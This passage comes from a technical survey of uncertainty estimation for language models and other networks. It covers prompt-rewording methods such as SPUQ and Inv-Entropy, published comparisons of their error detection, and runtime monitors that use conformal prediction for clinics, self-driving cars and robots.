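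Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on five models from the GPT and PaLM 2 families, using four sets of questions. They compared it with the likelihood of the answer, the model's stated confidence, and repeated sampling from an unchanged prompt. SPUQ had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases, about half that of the other methods on average. When ChatGPT summarized news articles, its ECE was 0.209 with SPUQ and 0.406 with repeated sampling. Rewording the prompt gave better calibration than the other two kinds of prompt change in more than half of the tests. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

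Some of this gain has little to do with rewording. Gao and colleagues chose the alteration, temperature and scoring rule by their ECE on 30 labelled questions. Higher temperatures lowered ECE because they made the answers more varied, which reduced the confidence of overconfident models. Like averaging over altered images, this can improve calibration without identifying any mistakes. Lower confidence can't explain the whole gain, because confidence also correlated better with accuracy under SPUQ in most cases. But SPUQ often changes wording and temperature together, and its score doesn't separate their effects.

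### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, begin with a mathematical argument for rewording. Let $f^*$ be the true answer to a question and $\hat f$ the model's answer, both simplified to a single number. Rewordings move the input only in directions that leave $f^*$ unchanged. For small random moves of size $\sigma$, the variance of the model's answers is approximately

$$\text{Var}[\hat f] \approx \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla \hat f\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

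where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^*$. If the model responds to changes that shouldn't matter, the gradients point in different directions and the variance is positive.

The formula compares gradients rather than answers, so a constant error does not affect it. Suppose a model overstates every historical figure's age at death by five years. Then $\hat f = f^* + 5$ and the two gradients are identical, so $\theta$ and the variance are both zero even though the answers are wrong under every wording.

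The method itself has five steps:

1. ChatGPT writes nine rewordings, which makes ten questions with the original.
2. The model answers each question several times.
3. An auxiliary language model measures how similar every pair of questions is, and how similar every pair of answers is.
4. The program divides each row of similarities by its sum. This gives two tables of probabilities, $P_x$ for questions and $P_y$ for answers. Each describes a random walk that tends to move from one item to a similar one.
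5. It multiplies the tables, so that each walk takes one step among the answers and then one among the questions, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{i} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = (P_yP_x)_{ii}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the walk ends on the question where it started. To account for random variation, the program repeats steps 3 to 5 with different selections from the repeated answers and averages the results.

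To see how the score behaves, suppose every pair of different questions has a similarity of 0.8, and answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for ten questions that are identical under the similarity measure. Scores are in nats.

| Answers to the ten questions | Questions 0.8 similar | Questions 1.0 similar |
|---|---|---|
| All Paris | 2.303 | 2.303 |
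| Five Paris, five Lyon | 2.334 | 2.303 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.566 | 2.303 |

The score rises with disagreement, as it should, but only if the questions differ measurably. If the rewordings are perfect, the score is constant whatever the model answers. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues detected errors better with a more aggressive way of rewording than with ChatGPT's rewordings, on all three question sets and with both models in their comparison. Their genetic algorithm swaps keywords for related words or deletes them, then cuts up and recombines the resulting sentences over several generations.

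The main results are for GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's rewordings. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Question set | Inv-Entropy | Semantic entropy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.788 | 0.579 | 0.734 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.740 | 0.679 | 0.726 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.703 | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.780 | 0.518 | 0.648 |
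| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.695 | 0.589 | 0.678 |

The advantage over semantic entropy is large on some datasets, but the lead over the best existing method exceeds the reported margin of error (mostly about 0.05) only on MMLU.

Song and colleagues also checked how often the score rises with the sampling temperature. Over four increasing temperatures, the score rose at every step for 19% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 4% for semantic entropy. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a score could pass it by tracking the temperature and still fail to find errors.

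### Asking what the question meant

Sometimes the answers vary because the question is unclear. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is the president of this country?", which can't be answered without knowing which country is meant. The question "What is 2+3?" is clear, so a model that can't answer it lacks knowledge.

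One method deliberately changes the meaning of the prompt. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and the program adds each one to the question separately. The model answers every clarified version, and the program splits the entropy of the pooled answers into two parts, the mutual information between answers and clarifications and the average entropy of the answers to each version. If the model gives confident but different answers to the clarified questions, the mutual information is high and the original question was ambiguous. If the model is still uncertain after clarification, the average entropy is high, which points to a gap in its knowledge.

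So the same formula has opposite interpretations in the two kinds of test. Disagreement between copies is a sign of a weakness in the model when the alterations preserve the question's meaning, but a sign of ambiguity in the question when they supply different meanings. Hou and colleagues call the remaining entropy "epistemic", but they grant that this departs from the usual definition and assumes that the question's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

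They also tried to imitate a deep ensemble by giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples before each question. The part of the uncertainty attributed to the data differed very little between ambiguous and clear questions, though it would have been much higher for the ambiguous ones if the method had worked.

A user can't tell from a single score for the whole question which words to fix. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide the mutual information among the ambiguous phrases. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank.

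The ShaQ method uses language models to find the ambiguous phrases, write possible readings of each, answer the question under every combination of readings, and group the answers. It then calculates how much clarifying each phrase reduces entropy. This reduction depends on which other phrases are already clear, so ShaQ averages it over every order in which the phrases could be clarified. The average is the phrase's Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players.

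In the bank question, if all readings are equally likely and the answer is yes only when the man is a customer and the bank holds money, one combination in four gives yes and the entropy is 0.811 bits. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.311 bits on average, and clarifying the other second removes the remaining 0.5. Each phrase's Shapley value is the average of those two figures, about 0.406 bits, and together they account for the full 0.811. A simpler rule that counts only what each phrase removes when clarified second would assign 0.5 bits to each, and their sum of 1 bit would exceed the total entropy.

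The calculation assumes that how one phrase is read doesn't affect which readings of another are plausible. This is doubtful in Lee and colleagues' own example, since they point out that mentioning a bank robber rules out reading "bank" as a riverbank.

They tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones on AmbigQA, a set of questions, and AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentences for testing logical inference.

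| Method | AmbigQA, AUROC | AmbiEnt, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 0.658 | 0.777 |
| Input clarification | 0.607 | 0.554 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.572 | 0.576 |

ShaQ has a large advantage on AmbiEnt, and the advantage persisted with two Gemini models. Its advantage on AmbigQA is less reliable. When GPT-5.4 mini produced and grouped the answers, ShaQ scored 0.636, slightly below input clarification at 0.646.

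These figures measure the detection of ambiguous questions, not wrong answers, so they can't be compared with SPUQ's or Inv-Entropy's. A system that detects an unclear question can ask the user to clarify. In a simulated medical interview, ShaQ marked a patient's phrase "pretty dark", about phlegm, as ambiguous, and the doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. If a system detects only that its answer is doubtful, it has to refer the case to someone else.

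### How rewording fails

The most obvious problem is that rewording a question can change its meaning. In the Jay-Z example, the question is whether it is "likely" that he will turn 60 first in one version and whether it is "possible" in another. These are different questions, even if the right answer to both is yes. The genetic algorithm behind some of the Inv-Entropy results carries a greater risk of this. If it replaces "melanoma" with the broader word "tumour", the correct answer may change, and a model that answers both questions correctly will look uncertain.

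Both SPUQ and Inv-Entropy use similarity to reduce the influence of bad rewordings. But similarity measures are worst at detecting the small differences that matter most. Wang and Zhang note that two answers can score as similar and still conflict on a name, date or quantity. The same presumably holds for questions such as "Which treatments are safe during pregnancy?" and "Which treatments are safe after pregnancy?", which share almost every word but differ in meaning.

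The model that writes the rewordings also makes mistakes. It may replace an unfamiliar drug name with a common one that looks similar, or misread a dialect word. If all the versions share the misreading, the answers can agree with each other while addressing the wrong question. This seems most likely for unusual prompts, where a warning would be most useful. Adding punctuation, as SPUQ does, avoids the problem because it needs no second model, but it also tests much less.

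Some false answers stay the same under every rewording, much like the "stubborn hallucinations" described earlier. A common misconception could produce them, since the training text would contain it in many phrasings. For example, a model trained on many versions of the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains would probably repeat it however the question was worded.

Wang and Zhang's results are consistent with this, though they concern resampling rather than rewording. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out false beliefs, and 0.761 across their other three sets. TruthfulQA was the only set tested as multiple choice, so misconceptions may not explain the whole difference. On TruthfulQA, asking the model to argue for each option before rating them all gave an AUROC of 0.858. A method that makes the model consider alternatives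 may detect errors that repeated answers share.

### Questions about pictures

Some language models accept a picture along with a question, and a program can alter either or both. For example, it might send a photograph of a lesion and a slightly brightened copy, each with two wordings of "Does this look like a melanoma?", and group the four answers.

Choosing alterations is harder than for a plain classifier because the question determines which ones are harmless. Flipping a photograph doesn't affect whether a lesion is a melanoma, but it reverses the answer to "Is the darker part on the left?" Brightening the photograph doesn't change that answer, but it can change the answer to "How dark is it?"

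Testing every picture with every wording also helps show which of the two causes the uncertainty. Suppose the model answers yes for the brightened copy under both wordings and no for the original under both. The entropy is one bit, and all of it comes from the picture. If the answer changes only with the wording, all of it comes from the wording. These cases can't be distinguished if the picture and the wording change together on each run. The two can also interact. If brightening changes the answer from no to yes under one wording and from yes to no under the other, averaging over wordings completely hides the model's sensitivity to brightness.

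Wang and Zhang observe that many uncertainty methods for vision-language models focus on the generated text. They add that uncertainty can also come from ambiguity in the image or from a failure to connect the image properly with the text. Their own tests use only text, so their rankings are not evidence about vision-language models.

### An independent comparison

Wang and Zhang's June 2026 evaluation is valuable because they developed neither SPUQ nor Inv-Entropy. It covers 24 methods that need only a model's output. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, and CoQA consists of conversations about a passage of text. GPT-5.1 judged whether the free-text answers were correct.

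The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models. Resampling methods used five answers to the same prompt, and the two rewording methods used the original question and four rewordings. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the resampled answers contradict the answer being scored. The stated-confidence result is for the best version of that method, in which the model lists several possible answers and divides 100% among them and "none of the above".

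| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.825 |

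On average, SPUQ ranked sixth of the eleven methods that compare several answers, and Inv-Entropy ranked last. All eleven averages lie within 0.03 of each other, so their order matters less than how they compare with asking the model to state its confidence. All four versions that average the model's stated confidence scored between 0.790 and 0.825, higher than every method that only compares answers. Asking the model for its confidence only once was less dependable, with averages from 0.698 to 0.771 depending on how the model had to express it.

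This comparison isn't perfectly even, because the methods that compare answers were all scored on the same set of answers, while averaged stated confidence also determined which answer was given and so was scored on its own set. Its accuracy was only about a percentage point higher, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The averages also hide a difference between datasets. On TriviaQA, SPUQ ranked first of the eleven and Inv-Entropy second, but on CoQA, SPUQ ranked second to last and Inv-Entropy last. A likely reason is that trivia questions stand alone, so they are easy to reword. A question in a conversation, such as "What did she do then?", depends on the passage and the earlier questions, and rewording it may easily lose that connection. Wang and Zhang suggest that scores on CoQA are low because its long contexts add uncertainty that comparing answers doesn't capture,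 but this affects resampling too.

The evaluation also casts doubt on the size of Inv-Entropy's original advantage. On TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy's AUROC was almost the same in both studies (0.788 and 0.799), but semantic entropy's rose from 0.579 in the original study to 0.768. Kernel language entropy, another rival, had scored between 0.333 and 0.360 on all five of Song and colleagues' question sets. Scores consistently that far below 0.5 mean that the method carried information but ranked answers in reverse, which suggests a fault in how Song and colleagues ran it. Wang and Zhang measured 0.781 for the same method. The two studies used different models, and Wang and Zhang gave Inv-Entropy only four rewordings instead of nine, so it might score higher with more.

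Inv-Entropy had the lowest average ECE of the eleven methods, at 0.120, compared with 0.145 for SPUQ and 0.156 for semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang treat these figures with caution because many of the scores had to be converted into probabilities first. The best version of averaged stated confidence had an ECE of 0.086.

SteerConf, one of the strongest methods in the evaluation, asks a model for an answer and a confidence under several instructions, some urging caution and others boldness. It multiplies the average confidence by two factors, one for how steady the confidence is and one for how often the answers agree. Its average AUROC was 0.826. However, the instructions can distort the stated confidence. GPT-5-mini responded so strongly to the most cautious one that its ECE reached 0.322 on TriviaQA and 0.440 on CoQA. A developer would have to check how a particular model responds to the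 instructions before treating the scores as probabilities.

A second large comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), surveys SPUQ and input clarification, but none of the 16 methods in its tests of direct answers rewords the prompt. The two methods that ranked highest measure how strongly resampled answers support each other. The plain probability of the answer came next. It needs only one run, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

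None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewording. SPUQ differs from semantic entropy in both its prompts and how it scores the answers. A cleaner test would apply one scoring rule to five answers from one prompt and to one answer from each of five versions of that prompt, at the same temperature.

### What researchers have tested under shift

All of the results on wrong answers so far come from ordinary question sets. None of the SPUQ, Inv-Entropy, or Wang and Zhang experiments compared a familiar set with a shifted one. Their results are evidence that rewording can find errors, but they don't show how well it does so when the subject, language or date changes.

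Shift is also harder to define for a language model than for the Barcelona classifier, because developers train these models on enormous collections of text and often don't publish the contents. A question set that looks new may have been in the training data. The clearest case of shift is a question about events after training ended, which the training data can't cover. When asked who won a recent election, a model may give answers that vary with the phrasing, which raises the uncertainty score, or it may name the previous winner under every wording, which keeps the score low.

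In 2024, Yufei Li and colleagues tested CodeLlama, a language model for code, under three realistic patterns of distribution shift in code. Probabilistic methods generally improved its calibration and uncertainty estimates, but their performance differed between calibration and error detection, much as it does for images. Because the study tested an older model on code analysis, it doesn't establish how well rewording questions measures uncertainty in open conversation.

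In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 "probes", small networks that predict from a language model's internal signals whether its answer is right. They tested the probes on questions increasingly unlike the training questions and measured how well a score ranks answers for rejection, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows results for a Llama model with eight billion weights.

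| Score | Short answers, probe trained on similar data | Short answers, probe trained on one different task | Long answers, similar data | Long answers, one different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple probe on the middle layers | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The probe is better when its training data come from the same task, but it loses about half its value on short answers when the training data come from another task. The answer's probability needs no training, so changing the probe's training data can't affect it. Rewording needs no training either, apart from any settings tuned on labelled questions, as SPUQ's were. The second row is constant because only the probe's training data changed, not the test questions, so it is no evidence that an untrained score stays reliable when the language model itself is given unfamiliar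 questions. The figures for long answers show that a score that works on short answers can be worthless on long ones even without a shift.

New languages have had less attention. *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) tests models' stated confidence in Marathi, an Indian language, before and after they attempt a problem, using translated factual questions and questions about local knowledge. It notes that many studies measure how well models answer across languages, but comparatively few examine whether models can estimate their own uncertainty.

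The model that rewords a Marathi question may handle Marathi no better than the model that answers it. The answers could then disagree because the rewordings are poor, or agree because the rewordings barely differ. Someone testing the method in a new language would need fluent speakers to check the rewordings as well as the answers.

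## Using the score as a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor runs beside a deployed model and acts on the model's uncertainty score. The simplest kind is selective prediction with a fixed threshold. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an alarm and does something safer than using the model's answer. The clinic's software might withhold the diagnosis or send the photograph to a dermatologist, and a self-driving car might pull over.

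### Setting the threshold

Developers have to choose the threshold before they know what will go wrong. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) therefore sets it by false alarms alone. Developers run the model on past data and pick the threshold at which the monitor rejects an acceptable share of the correct answers, such as 10%. Past errors are a poorer guide because new conditions may cause different kinds of errors.

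The experiments tested this with plain confidence, dropout and ensembles on four image datasets. The table shows the results for plain confidence on ImageNet, averaged over eight networks, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pictures | 74% | 50% |
| Answers accepted | 79% | 54% |
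| Accuracy of accepted answers | 84% | 75% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 51% | 73% |
| Right answers rejected | 10% | 19% |
| Accepted and wrong, out of all pictures | 13% | 14% |

Corruption nearly doubled the number of errors, but the share of errors that got past the monitor hardly changed. However, the monitor rejected almost half of the pictures, and its false alarm rate rose to nearly twice the rate chosen on past data. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the monitor accepted 79% of the corrupted pictures, and only 61% of those answers were right. A high confidence threshold doesn't make the accepted answers safe either, as the skin classifier's errors in New York showed.

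Weiss and Tonella found no score that was best on every collection and at every threshold, although ensembles ranked well overall. About 20 samples were enough for most scores, but not for the share of samples with a different predicted class. That score takes so few values that a developer may be unable to achieve a chosen false alarm rate. Label stability over a few altered copies has the same problem.

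### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of its inputs, and a monitor catches 80% of those errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right answers. That sounds like a good monitor. But right answers are 99 times as common as wrong ones, so most alarms come from them. With error rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

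$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.008}{0.008+0.099}\approx 7.5\%$$

Now let a shift raise the error rate to 20% and cut detection to 50%, with false alarms still at 10% of right answers.

| Out of 10,000 outputs | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers with an alarm | 80 | 1,000 |
| Right answers with an alarm | 990 | 800 |
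| Share of alarms that are real | 7.5% | 55.6% |
| Wrong answers without an alarm | 20 | 1,000 |

After the shift, 10% of all outputs are wrong and carry no warning, 50 times as many as before. A dermatologist who sees only the flagged photographs would think the monitor had improved, because more than half of the alarms are now real.

To find the missed errors, the clinic has to check some of the photographs that raised no alarm. After the shift, a random sample of 100 of these would contain about 12 wrong diagnoses on average. Before the shift, a sample of that size would have had about an 80% chance of containing none.

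A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If 7.5% of alarms are real, a dermatologist reviews about 13 photographs for each error found. That effort is worthwhile for melanoma, where a missed case can be fatal, but probably not for a program that sorts holiday pictures. However, people may stop paying attention to alarms that are nearly always false.

### How the decision rule changes the result

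Whether a score is useful also depends on the rule that turns it into referrals. Maganti tested this by tracing blood vessels in retinal photographs, where a monitor can refer single pixels for review. The study used six flipped or rotated copies of each photograph, or 30 runs of dropout, with three rules:

- A global threshold refers every pixel above one fixed level of uncertainty.
- An adaptive threshold refers the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each photograph.
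- A confidence-aware rule multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by $1-c$, where $c=2|p-0.5|$ and $p$ is the probability that the pixel belongs to a vessel.

The third rule prioritizes borderline pixels. If two pixels have an uncertainty of 0.05 but vessel probabilities of 0.52 and 0.92, their scores are 0.048 and 0.008, so the reviewer sees the first before the second.

| Signal and rule | Pixels referred | Fall in error rate on the remaining pixels |
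|---|---|---|
| Dropout, global | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout, confidence-aware | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| TTA, global | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| TTA, confidence-aware | 12.1% | 55.1% |
| TTA, adaptive | 25.0% | 79.5% |

With dropout, changing the rule almost doubled the benefit while cutting referrals by two thirds. With TTA, part of the adaptive rule's lead comes from referring more pixels. When both rules referred 20% of pixels, the adaptive rule reduced the error rate by 61.3% and the confidence-aware rule by 60.7%. Even in the best row, only about one in five referred pixels was wrong, because the network misclassified only 6.4% of all pixels.

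TTA also detected misclassified pixels better than an ensemble of five networks (AUROC 0.881 versus 0.833) and took less than a quarter of the time. Maganti attributes TTA's strength to the task, since the errors cluster along vessel edges and thin tips, where flipping or rotating the image tends to change the output. However, the test set had only 20 photographs, and the comparison assigns the single network an AUROC of 0.5 instead of scoring its plain confidence, which was a strong baseline in other studies.

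Maganti's evidence on shift is mixed. On retinal photographs from two other collections, the AUROC for error detection barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other, although the vessel tracings became less accurate. Slight noise and blur did far more damage. They shrank the reduction in error rate after adaptive referral from 45.6% to 7.9%, though the reduction was 25.0% with much stronger noise and blur. These results undercut the study's claim that the signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data. Maganti doesn't name the signal behind these figures, but the starting values are closer to the dropout results than to TTA's.

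The adaptive rule refers a quarter of every photograph, whether the tracing is nearly perfect or worthless, so users can't detect a shift from the number of referrals. Maganti suggests checking the AUROC on a small labelled sample at each new site, and referring whole photographs instead of pixels if it drops below about 0.70.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, is a way of choosing a threshold. It produces a set of answers with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

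To apply it to averaged confidence, the clinic could collect 99 photographs that were not used in training and have known diagnoses. For each, it computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the averaged probability of the correct diagnosis. It takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A melanoma probability of 0.9 gives the set "melanoma", and 0.6 gives "melanoma or harmless". The clinic can treat a set with both diagnoses as a reason to refer the patient.

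The new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability. The guarantee therefore holds for any scoring method, however poor, although a poor one will produce more sets that contain both diagnoses.

This describes all the photographs as a group. Suppose 60% of them get both diagnoses, which can't be wrong. The permitted misses may then all fall among the other 40%, so a quarter of the patients who receive a single diagnosis could receive the wrong one.

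The argument also requires the old and new photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the Sydney camera makes the classifier's errors worse, Sydney scores will tend to rank near the top, and the set will omit the right diagnosis more than 10% of the time.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues used data on aerofoil noise to measure how much coverage prediction intervals lose under shift. Their intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and did so 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data. When they oversampled some kinds of measurement to create a shift, coverage fell to 82.2%.

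They restored it by weighting each past example by how much more common such inputs are in the new data. Suppose that patients over 70 supply 10% of the Barcelona photographs and 40% of the Sydney ones. Each photograph of an older patient then gets a weight of 4, and each of the others a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. With the correct weights, coverage on the aerofoil data returned to 90.8%. It also varied more from trial to trial, because weighting makes the sample effectively smaller. A common estimate of the effective size is

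$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 100 Barcelona photographs, 10 of them from older patients, this gives 100²/200, or 50.

Weighting requires that the relation between photograph and diagnosis stays the same, and that the clinic knows the weights or can estimate them well from many unlabelled photographs. It also requires some overlap between the Barcelona and Sydney photographs. If no Barcelona photograph has the Sydney camera's blue tint, the clinic has no similar photographs to weight more heavily.

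A different approach moves the threshold after each result. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the target miss rate $\alpha$ and adjust a working value $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives larger sets. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the paper's $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. On share prices, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive one kept coverage near 90%.

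Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change. For those settings, the gap after $T$ predictions is at most $181/T$. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and under 2 points after 10,000, so the assumption-free guarantee takes many predictions to become useful. The average can also be close to the target despite a month of frequent misses. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses the delay by also revising past predictions. In simulations, its method kept coverage close to 90% after a sudden shift, while rival methods struggled to adapt.

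All this depends on learning the right answer soon after each prediction. A trader learns the next day how far the price moved, but the clinic may wait weeks for a biopsy, and it will never get one for most of the moles that the classifier labels harmless.

### Monitors for cars and robots

In driving, a monitor must warn early enough for someone to act. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with a network that steers a simulated car at 30 miles an hour. They trained the network in sunny weather and collected 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some came from rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others from deliberately faulty versions of the network.

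The monitor takes the highest uncertainty in each short window of driving and compares it with a threshold fitted to sunny laps. Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure, since earlier work suggests that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at that speed. SelfOracle, an older monitor, measures how poorly a separate network reconstructs the camera image.

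| Monitor | Alarms that were real | Failures predicted, average | Failures predicted 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% |

The small ensemble was also the fastest, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.6 for dropout. The ensemble of 50 predicted every failure three seconds ahead in darkness and severe weather, but only 70% in milder weather. Mild shifts may be the greater danger if they cause failures but change the uncertainty too little for the monitor to detect.

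These figures are somewhat optimistic because Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that worked best on the test failures. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are, and their test contained many. The ensembles used a threshold meant to give false alarms in 0.1% of normal windows. If a window lasts one second, that is 3.6 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

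A robot's monitor checks each run many times, which makes a false alarm during the run more likely. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate at each of 50 independent checks would interrupt 92% of successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore applies conformal prediction to whole runs. One version records the highest score in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of those values, so that the false alarm rate applies to the run rather than to each check. Another lets the threshold change during the run, because uncertainty is often lowest at the start. Both versions limit false alarms without guaranteeing that the monitor will detect failures.

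The exact calculation matters when samples are small. Suppose a developer has 20 successful runs and wants at most 5% false alarms. Using the highest of the 20 scores as the threshold gives a false alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. Using the second highest, which is the plain 95th percentile, gives 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain percentile, so it describes its error level as approximate.

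Robot researchers also separate unfamiliar inputs from failures. A robot may see a new tablecloth and still pick up the cup, and it may hesitate between two good ways of doing so. The 2025 study therefore combines a score for unfamiliar camera images with one for uncertain actions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) goes further and uses separate predictors, one to recognize seven kinds of altered input and another to estimate the risk of failure. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.)

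Monitors also get their extra predictions from different sources. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how much the proposed actions differ. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares consecutive plans, so it needs no repeated runs. The robot plans several movements ahead, carries out some of them and plans again, so the plans overlap. The monitor treats differences between plans for the same moment as a warning. It also measures how far the model's internal signals are from those in training.

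The work of Weiss and Tonella and of Grewal and colleagues shows how to build a monitor from an uncertainty score. Neither group tested altered copies of the input, so their work isn't evidence that TTA would predict a car's failures as well as an ensemble does.

### Monitoring a whole stream

The clinic might also ask whether its classifier has become less accurate this month. This is easier to answer than whether one diagnosis is wrong, because random differences between photographs average out. Suppose a new camera raises the average uncertainty score by a fifth of a standard deviation. A single photograph's score then hardly distinguishes the new camera from the old one (AUROC of about 0.56), but the average over 400 photographs moves by four times its standard error, which would be very hard to miss.

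*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests such an alarm on models that screen text for harmful content. All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered it. In 694 tests (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and a matching unshifted stream triggered no alarm. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers. The slowest combination took an average of 94 steps to detect text that switches between languages, so a stream alarm can come too late for the first cases affected.

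The threshold is hard to set because real streams have patterns even when nothing has gone wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on shuffled data. On two real streams in their natural order, the false alarm rate was between 68% and 99%, because the data were already drifting. Thresholds set on the natural order removed those false alarms but left almost no ability to detect the problem the researchers added.

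Inputs can also change without reducing accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes detectors that raise alarms at harmless shifts. It tracks disagreement between models and proves, under certain assumptions, that its method flags shifts that reduce performance but not harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) directly tests whether a model's running error has risen too far above its normal level.

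Altered copies are more convincing here than as an alarm on single inputs. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compare each picture with one altered copy. If the two predictions differ, the picture scores zero. If they agree, its "effective invariance" is

$$\text{EI}=\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t}$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the confidences in the shared answer. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. Averaging over a dataset gives a number that requires no labels.

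Deng and colleagues computed the score for three networks on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, perturbing the images with quarter-turn rotations and conversion to grey. For each network, the average score rose and fell with accuracy, with a correlation above 0.93. When the dataset was held fixed, the average also tracked accuracy across 150 networks. Confidence alone tracked accuracy less closely, as did a measure of spread based on how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The spread measure correlated well with accuracy on ordinary pictures (−0.86, where negative is the expected direction), but its correlations on three shifted datasets were between −0.30 and 0.13. Combining agreement with confidence therefore seems more reliable under shift than using spread alone.

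Deng and colleagues warn that a network built to ignore rotation could score highly even if its accuracy is low. They also didn't test photographs from different parts of the world, a shift that resembles the move from Barcelona to Sydney more than added blur does.

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, use only the share of altered copies that receive the most common label. That kind of score ranked single predictions poorly in Kalita and Singh's tests, but it worked well for whole datasets. Ng and colleagues evaluated over 3,000 models on images and text. The table gives the image results as $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain.

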